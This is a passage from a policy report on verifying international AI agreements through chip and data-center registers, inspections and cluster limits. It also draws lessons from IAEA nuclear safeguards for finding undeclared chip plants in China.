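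Huawei holds the records for Ascend chips. Outsiders could compare them with independent production estimates, but those are too rough to show reliably whether the records are complete. Suppose Huawei declared 1.2 million chips for 2026 and Epoch AI still estimated 1.5 million. The other 300,000 would have the computing power of about 177,000 H100s, and they might be in a secret data center or might never have existed.

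### Registering data centers

The members would also have to agree on what counts as a data center. A power threshold would be simple, but it would include many sites that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite estimates that about 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts and that over 80 percent of data center power goes to work other than AI. Some of these sites run classified government networks. Scher and Thiergart would therefore concentrate on tracking chips, though they think an agreement would benefit from monitoring data centers too.

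Aarne and Petrie would register chips and data centers. Inspectors checking a registered chip without a guarantee processor would confirm that its owner still controlled it and that it had not become part of a powerful unregistered cluster. At a registered data center, they would look for unregistered clusters.

### A limit on clusters without the feature

Small clusters of ordinary chips could stay in use, but clusters above a certain size would need extra oversight or be illegal. Aarne and Petrie do not specify that size. For comparison, the US rule of November 2026, which has a different purpose, sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Used as a cluster limit, that threshold would allow about 760 H100s, 1,500 Ascend 950s or 6,000 V100s.

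As with the system rule discussed earlier, an operator could divide a large job among clusters just below the limit. The run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 286 such clusters, even if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency. The US rule addresses this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centers", sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. A cluster limit could also add up linked clusters.

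Like the threshold for individual chips, the limit would need regular revision. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a cluster at the limit could do work that needs nine such clusters today. Aarne and Petrie are less worried, because the same advances help developers with more chips to stay ahead and build defences. That is a good argument if the aim is to govern the most capable models, but a much weaker one if a particular capability, such as designing a weapon, is dangerous regardless of who else has it.

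### Random inspection

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so they would choose sites at random. The earlier formula for sampling finished devices also works for sites, if inspectors recognise a violation whenever they see it. If they visit 10 percent of sites a year, a secret six-month training run at a single registered site would have only a 5 percent chance of discovery, but a run across 44 sites would have a 90 percent chance. Inspectors should therefore visit the largest sites much more often, or watch them continuously. Aarne and Petrie suggest placing tamper-resistant cameras where they can't reveal what the cluster is computing.

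Operators also need a way to remove chips from the register. Aarne and Petrie propose that a trusted facility destroy failed guarantee devices, and the same requirement could apply to ordinary accelerators.

### Monitoring the chips that stay

An operator that wanted to keep a larger cluster could have its chips retrofitted or allow monitoring devices on the network. The monitoring would have to be cheap enough for operators to accept. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, sets a target of less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. For 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each, those limits are $15 million and $1.5 million.

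The draft relies on guards and cameras as well as electronics, because its author doubts that seals alone can stop a state from tampering. Staff would have to record who enters the building and which devices they touch, and check a random sample of the equipment. This monitoring would be available sooner than a new chip design, but the staff would have to stay for as long as the agreement lasts.

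### The nearest legal precedents

The United States and China have both tried to control which chips data centers use or who can use them. None of their rules requires a governance feature.

In May 2025, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US law because of how they were made. Their designers probably used American software, or their manufacturer used equipment based on American technology. Sending the design files to the foundry and the finished chips back to the designer therefore probably required US licences. If nobody obtained them, anyone who knowingly uses the chips may also be breaking the law. Penalties can include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges.

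BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but its warning covers any chip that meets the 3A090 definition and comes from a company headquartered in China, which would include the Ascend 950. Companies may still obtain a chip solely to test its capabilities. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) quotes the announcement as saying that using Ascends "anywhere in the world" violates the controls. The guidance itself says only that use "risks violating" them, and it lets users comply by confirming that the licences exist.

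China's reported rule works in the opposite direction, requiring new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers* (2025). Regulators ordered projects less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and said they would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The report relies on two unnamed sources, who did not know whether the order applied nationwide. The order could affect many projects, since most Chinese data centers have received some state money.

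*China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national data-center network that would run on 80 percent Chinese technology. If that share applied to accelerators and only foreign companies fitted the governance feature, at most a fifth of the network's accelerators would have it. China's policy shows that a government can keep a whole class of chips out of its data centers, but this policy excludes the chips that a foreign mandate could reach.

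The US rule of November 2026 is the most useful model, although it regulates customers. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the sender knows the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. BIS decides on applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops. A data center operator that starts serving such customers later needs a licence at that point. Overseas data centers that serve companies in these countries also have to identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026).

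Data centers that already provided this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about earlier arrangements could be challenged. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) had told legitimate data center operators that they could keep using chips already installed if they otherwise followed the rules. A mandate would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because operators would have to change or switch off equipment that was legal when they bought it.

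Companies have responded quickly to the rule. 정 cites a report that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, all of which now need licences for advanced chips under another part of the rule. Damac, an Emirati company that had reportedly supplied computing power to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia a day after the rule took effect. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

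The rule could also reduce the share of Chinese computing that a manufacturing mandate covers. Before the rule took effect, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies' remote access to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Most of that computing would come from Nvidia chips, which the mandate could cover. Kok and colleagues expect the restrictions to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips instead.

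### Which chips a data center rule would reach

For chips without the feature, a mandate could use the November rule's threshold, its treatment of linked sites and its duty to report later changes. The table assumes that China stays out of the manufacturing mandate but that every country with a listed data center has joined the data center rule.

| Chips | Manufacturing mandate | Data center rule |
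|---|---|---|
| A large Ascend cluster at a registered site | Missed | Covered |
| A large cluster of H100s made before the mandate | Missed | Covered |
| 6,001 V100s in one cluster | Missed if they are below the chip threshold | Covered |
| 2,300 RTX 4090s on server boards | Missed if consumer chips are exempt | Covered |
| New Nvidia chips at a hidden site | Covered | Missed |
| Ascends at a hidden site | Missed | Missed |

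The fifth row is the best reason to have both rules. Inspectors can't check a building they don't know about, but a location check or licence inside an Nvidia chip could still work there.

If China also rejected the data center rule, the rule would change very little, since almost all of Huawei's Ascend chips appear to stay in China. A ban everywhere else might matter more later, because it would deny Huawei export customers.

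If China joined, the rule could cover most of SMIC's production without opening SMIC to outsiders. If outsiders monitored 90 percent of the Ascends made in 2026, those chips and Nvidia's would bring the share of that year's computing power with either the feature or outside monitoring to more than 99 percent, compared with 96 percent under the manufacturing mandate alone. But the remaining Ascends would have as much computing power as 88,000 H100s, enough in theory to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 44 days.

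### Finding a hidden data center

Power use is a good clue to a large site. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, so the 217,000 in the example would need about 260 megawatts, which is what nearly 240,000 American homes use. A new power line to an unexplained building of that size would attract attention.

A state could avoid this by dividing the chips among 44 sites of about 5,000 each. Each site would draw six megawatts, which is easy to hide in an existing factory, military base or ordinary data center, and a government might also generate the power itself. New chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as those of the year before, so the same computing power would need only about 1.5 megawatts after three years. Ascend chips are less efficient, which makes their sites slightly easier to find, but probably not enough to matter at this scale.

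The sites would have to work together on one model. Google has already trained models across several data centers, and researchers are developing methods that exchange data less often. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state would accept an efficiency penalty for spreading out the training. A 30 percent penalty, for example, would raise the number of sites from 44 to 57. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also assume that dispersed training will work well, and conclude that rules have to cover small data centers. Their assumption is sensible for an agreement between rivals, though nobody has publicly shown that 50 hidden sites full of Ascend chips could train a leading model.

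Satellite images have the same weakness as power data. They can show new buildings, substations and cooling equipment. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for unexplained construction and industrial buildings that could hold computers. But some powerful chips, including those in Huawei's Atlas 850E, don't need liquid cooling. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other evidence. Harack and colleagues think outside observation can show the general pattern of a country's investment but can't reliably show what its computers are doing.

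People may be harder to hide than buildings. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work, all of which need little new technology. If 44 sites had 20 knowledgeable workers each, and each worker had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be 59 percent. The real chance could be much lower, because a government could choose loyal staff, punish their families, or hide the project's purpose from most of them. Dispersing the chips still raises the cheat's risk of exposure, since every extra site needs more people and is another place that intelligence agencies could find.

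Scher and Thiergart conclude that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for the buildings that house them. Tracking works well for TSMC's customers. For SMIC's chips, it depends on access to the factory or its records, and China would be withholding that access if it accepted only a data center rule.

### Cost, secrecy and intrusion

The register itself would be cheap, but hiring enough inspectors would be expensive. The United States had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and reportedly plans to have 20 by the end of 2026 and 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. Even if all 65 had no other duties and covered only the 500 or so data centers above 10 megawatts, each would have about eight to inspect. Searching for sites of 1 or 2 megawatts would take far more people.

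Secrecy is a harder problem because an inspector who confirms that a cluster is legal may also learn about a company's model or a military programme. Exempting military sites would avoid this but give a government an obvious place to put its Ascend chips. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so inspectors don't have to enter them. External monitoring, such as Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, can also keep confidential data inside the building. The working draft proposes teams of inspectors from varied backgrounds who watch each other, because a bribed inspector could defeat the electronic safeguards.

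Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also hinder innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs it. They would limit it to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Exempting smaller projects protects universities and small companies, but the exemption is difficult to maintain if 50 small sites can work together as one large one. Inspectors would have to visit many of those sites to establish that they were unconnected.

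Inspectors will also find faults that look like cheating. A software error may keep a monitoring record from matching, and the working draft calls for an agreed series of further checks before anyone alleges a violation. A refusal to allow those checks would be easier to judge. Baker and colleagues suggest that members could treat refusal as a violation in itself, so they could act without first proving what was in the building.

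## Nuclear safeguards as a guide to finding undeclared chip plants

Inspectors can account for a country's accelerators only if they know about every plant that makes them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Almost every country has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the agency check its nuclear material, but a country can still cheat by building a secret plant. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how well the agency's methods have worked and which could apply to AI chips. Baker was also the lead author of the later RAND paper on verification.

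### How Iraq hid its programme

The IAEA's system of accounts and inspections, called "safeguards", concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting enough weapon-grade material is the hardest part of making a bomb. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares the facilities that hold nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

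Safeguards work well at declared facilities, where Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material. For plutonium, the International Atomic Energy Agency sets that quantity at 8 kilograms, its estimate of what one weapon needs.

Iraq used secret facilities instead, some in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. It came close to making a weapon, and other countries discovered how close only after defeating it in the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's declaration was correct, meaning the listed material was where Iraq said it was. They had little power to check whether the declaration was complete, meaning it left nothing out.

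The negotiators of the early agreements had accepted this weakness because they expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants, thought most states could not build all the necessary facilities alone, and believed states would reject far-reaching inspections. The IAEA could request a special inspection of a suspicious site, but in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under these agreements without the agency noticing.

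### What the Additional Protocol added

After 1991 the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples. Other changes needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. According to the agency, the protocol's main aim was to give assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones.

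The Protocol requires much wider declarations. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), a state has to report on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture and export of nuclear equipment. It also has to declare other buildings on nuclear sites, the kind of place where Iraq hid its work. Baker points out that these duties help even when a state lies. If inspectors find a centrifuge factory that the state should have declared, the omission is itself strong evidence of a secret programme.

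"Complementary access" lets inspectors visit places outside the routine schedule. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* describes two grounds for a visit: to check for undeclared material and activities, or to settle a question about whether a declaration is correct and complete. The IAEA can choose any location in the country but must give at least 24 hours' notice, or only two hours for some inspections at declared facilities.

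This power has limits. At a location the state has not declared, inspectors start by taking environmental samples. They can look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't resolve the question. A state that says it can't provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring site or in some other way.

An inspector takes an environmental sample by wiping a cloth over a surface and sending the cloth to a laboratory. Uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles, so a sample can reveal work that the state denies.

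The agency then considers all the evidence about a state together. If it finds no sign that the state has diverted declared nuclear material or has any undeclared material or activities, it can draw its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. It can do this only for states with both agreements in force.

### The record since 1997

Baker knows of no state that has tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or weapon material while an Additional Protocol was in force. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the Protocol is voluntary and states with something to hide are less likely to accept it. According to the IAEA, only 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol on 30 June 2025.

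Even with the Protocol, establishing that a declaration is complete takes a long time. For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements. For another 61, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. The unresolved share was about the same in 2019 and 2021, so a new inspectorate for chips should expect many inconclusive results.

The agency also depends heavily on intelligence from governments. Baker counts four countries where it investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it began investigating mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the war. Its ordinary procedures did not provide the first lead in any of the four. Intelligence agencies need the IAEA too, because other governments are more likely to believe international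 inspectors than a rival's spies.

In Iran, the IAEA detected undeclared nuclear work but could not make the government explain it. While Iran's Additional Protocol was in effect, inspectors sampled three suspected sites and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. Iran later stopped applying the Protocol. The head of the IAEA has since said that the agency cannot give assurance that the programme is entirely peaceful unless Iran helps resolve the outstanding questions. The IAEA (2025) reported in November that inspectors had returned to many of the sites left undamaged by the military attacks in June, but full inspections had not resumed.

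### The same tools at a chip plant

Most of these tools have an equivalent in chipmaking, but environmental sampling does not.

| Nuclear safeguard | Equivalent for chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | Counts of wafers, dies and finished accelerators | Operators can report good dies as scrap |
| Declarations of plants and equipment makers | Register of chip, memory and packaging plants, their machines and the companies that make those machines | Many machines also make ordinary chips |
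| Complementary access | Short-notice visits to suspected plants | The state can delay or refuse |
| Environmental sampling | None; an unregistered chip is the nearest thing to a trace | The chip may never leave a secret site |
| Satellite images and trade records | Signs of construction, heat and power use; purchases of tools and materials | A legal chip plant has similar signs and needs |
| Interviews and tips | Contact with engineers and suppliers' staff | The state can choose and threaten its staff |

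Baker describes three ways to produce accelerators secretly: a declared plant could report less than it makes, it could contain undeclared machines, or the state could build an undeclared plant. Instruments on the machines would help detect underreporting by recording how many wafers pass through. To find undeclared machines, inspectors could check the building against its floor plan, as the IAEA does, and look for hidden rooms.

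Inspectors could also watch everything that leaves the plant. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed up to 30 people outside a missile plant in the other's territory. They checked only objects large enough to hold a banned missile. Chips are much harder to watch because a standard carrier of 25 wafers fits in a car. At the yields used earlier, one carrier could hold the logic dies for about 640 Ascend 950s after packaging losses. Inspectors would have to search ordinary deliveries, so counting wafers inside the plant seems more practical.

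Records of material shipments have already helped in a nuclear case. Syria had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation, and told the IAEA that it was for hospital treatment rooms. According to the shipping documents, it was for filtering acid. The contradiction added to the evidence that a building Israel had bombed was a secret reactor. Similar checks could cover silicon wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and spare parts for chipmaking machines. But in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI chips to be worth tracking.

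Satellites could reveal the construction of a large new plant, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for heat as well. Neither method shows which chips a plant makes. Electricity use is more useful for confirming that a known plant has shut down, a simpler task that *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes.

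The lack of a chemical trace from AI chip production matters most when inspectors follow up a tip. Swabs can pick up uranium at an enrichment site after the centrifuges have been removed, but an empty clean room may have made AI chips, phone chips or nothing. To find out which, inspectors would need machines, design files, wafers or a witness. A teardown might link an unregistered accelerator to SMIC's process, but if a hidden plant used the same process, its chips might look the same as those from a declared line.

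### Registering plants and equipment

Like Aarne and Petrie, Scher and Thiergart would start with a register. Companies at each critical step of the supply chain would list their production sites and document every transfer of components.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most demanding version, in the form of a draft treaty. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. Inspectors would track each chip from the logic and memory plants through packaging to its installation in a declared data center. A plant that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also cap total annual production to prevent any member from building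 up a large stock and then leaving the treaty.

The draft treats chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell each other accelerators, but the council, initially the United States and China, would have to agree unanimously to any transfer of equipment. Scher and colleagues reason that an accelerator is useful for a few years, while a machine can keep producing chips for many years after its owner leaves the treaty. The United States could therefore veto China's equipment imports, and China could veto new machines for plants in Arizona. Such an arrangement seems very hard to negotiate.

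Taiwan needs a special arrangement because TSMC makes most leading accelerators there and China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

The inspections themselves look affordable. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and its verification budget for 2022 was roughly $150 million. If a chip register covered 500 plants, the same number of inspections would allow almost six visits to each plant a year. Only a few plants can make leading accelerators, so most of the 500 would be ordinary chip factories, included because they could contain a hidden line.

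### How small a hidden plant could be

Scher and Thiergart judge that it would be very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret. They think tracking critical parts, such as EUV lithography machines, could probably prevent covert production for years, and that rules backed by whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect it. They discuss this only briefly and leave a fuller analysis to others. Two similar assumptions failed in Iraq: that the technology was too hard for a state to master alone, and that someone would report a secret plant.

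The claim has better support in chipmaking. A chip plant needs hundreds of specialised machines, and only one or two companies in the world supply some types. But the claim is stronger for a country starting from nothing than for China, which already has the engineers, the machines and a working process.

A hidden plant in China could also be fairly small. The training run of 10²⁷ operations used as an example earlier would take about 430,000 Ascend 950s for six months. Each has two logic dies, 80 percent of packages work, and a wafer yields about 64 good dies:

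wafers needed = 430,000 × 2 ÷ (0.8 × 64) = about 16,800

That is 1,400 wafers a month for a year, or about 2 percent of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for 2026. If only 20 percent of the dies worked, the plant would need about 3,100 wafers a month, or 5 percent.

The plant would also need few lithography machines. If each wafer needed 100 exposures, 1,400 wafers a month would require 140,000 exposures. One machine running nonstop and exposing 200 wafers an hour could do 144,000 a month. A real plant would need several machines, because they break down and different layers need different types, but a register that left out perhaps half a dozen of them could miss the whole plant.

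High-bandwidth memory would be harder to hide. At the 25 percent yield assumed earlier for CXMT, the same accelerators would need about 10,000 memory wafers a month, seven times as many as the logic wafers. A government could avoid this by making Ascend 950PRs instead, which use ordinary memory that it could buy without attracting attention.

All this favours hiding a line inside a declared factory over building a secret one. The hidden line would use less than 0.3 percent as many wafers as all SMIC's declared plants combined, and its power use and deliveries would blend in with theirs. This is close to what Iraq did, so inspectors who relied on a register of AI chip plants alone would look in the wrong places. The register should also include plants that make phone and car chips, at least where they have suitable lithography machines.

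The longer a secret chip project takes, the more likely it is to be discovered. Suppose the line takes two years to build and runs for one, the last wafers take eight months to become accelerators, and the training run lasts six months. The whole project would take about 50 months. A 10 percent chance of discovery each year would mean about a 36 percent chance over that period, and a 30 percent annual chance would mean 77 percent. Nobody knows the true annual figure, but even with modest surveillance, inspectors would have several years to find the project. Nuclear inspectors often have much less time, since the IAEA has to check some material every month to catch a diversion before the material could be made into a weapon.

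Tracking skilled workers may offer the best chance of finding an undeclared plant. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts worldwide have the skills for frontier AI development, chip design or fabrication, and suggest checking that they are not working on secret projects. A sudden move of lithography engineers from SMIC to an unexplained employer would be a useful clue. However, such tracking would seriously intrude on their lives, and China would have to let foreigners help, since leaving China to do the tracking itself would defeat the purpose.

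### A producer that nobody needs to find

The Additional Protocol deals with states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons and may be breaking that promise. China has made no such promise about AI chips, so the closer comparison is with the four countries that stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or left it, and went on to build weapons. Better detection of secret plants would not have stopped those countries.

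Aside from persuasion, an agreement's main tool against an outsider is to refuse it supplies. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, which would also give countries a reason to join. Export controls already deny China EUV machines and the best accelerators, so the new threat would be losing the older immersion machines, spare parts and maintenance that SMIC can still buy. That loss could matter a lot, because a plant's output gradually falls if it can't replace worn parts.

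If China joined, members should negotiate broad access at the start, because the IAEA's experience with the Protocol suggests that access is slow to add later. Some of the agency's improvements in the 1990s needed only a majority vote and spread quickly. Those that each state had to ratify took years longer, and many states still have not accepted them.

### If China makes its own tools

Equipment tracking depends on records that the inspected country does not control. ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan make nearly all of the world's immersion lithography machines, so inspectors could compare the two companies' deliveries to China with the machines in Chinese plants:

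missing machines = imports + domestic production − exports − scrapped machines − machines that inspectors find

As long as domestic production is close to zero, outsiders can check most of this sum themselves. Second-hand sales complicate the check, but the original supplier often still services the machine and knows where it is. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a model for new purchases. Iran had to get approval through a UN commission for a wide range of nuclear-related imports, so an unapproved shipment was a violation whatever its purpose.

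Once Chinese companies make the machines, outsiders lose that independent count. If a toolmaker declared 20 lithography machines a year and built 26, the six undeclared machines would be enough for the hidden line in the example. Wasil and colleagues identify the same weakness in customs data, which a country can evade by manufacturing chips locally. Press reports in 2025 said that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made immersion machine and that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, although it had not yet produced working chips.

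Making a complete set of chipmaking tools domestically is much harder than making one lithography machine. A hidden line also needs equipment for etching, depositing materials and measuring defects, and Chinese lithography machines may still contain foreign lenses or lasers. Tracking remains somewhat useful as long as at least one essential tool or part comes only from abroad. Scher and Thiergart add a more distant worry, that highly capable AI could help find new ways of making chips that bypass the present supply chain altogether.

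The Additional Protocol addressed domestic centrifuge production by requiring states to declare their centrifuge factories. A chip agreement could likewise register Chinese toolmakers, put a serial number on each important machine and send inspectors to the assembly halls. That would restore an independent count of the machines, but it would also give foreigners access to an industry that China built to escape foreign control.

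If an agreement began while most of SMIC's lithography machines were still foreign, inspectors could build the first register from the suppliers' delivery records. If it began after Chinese machines had replaced them, inspectors would have to rely mainly on China's own declaration.
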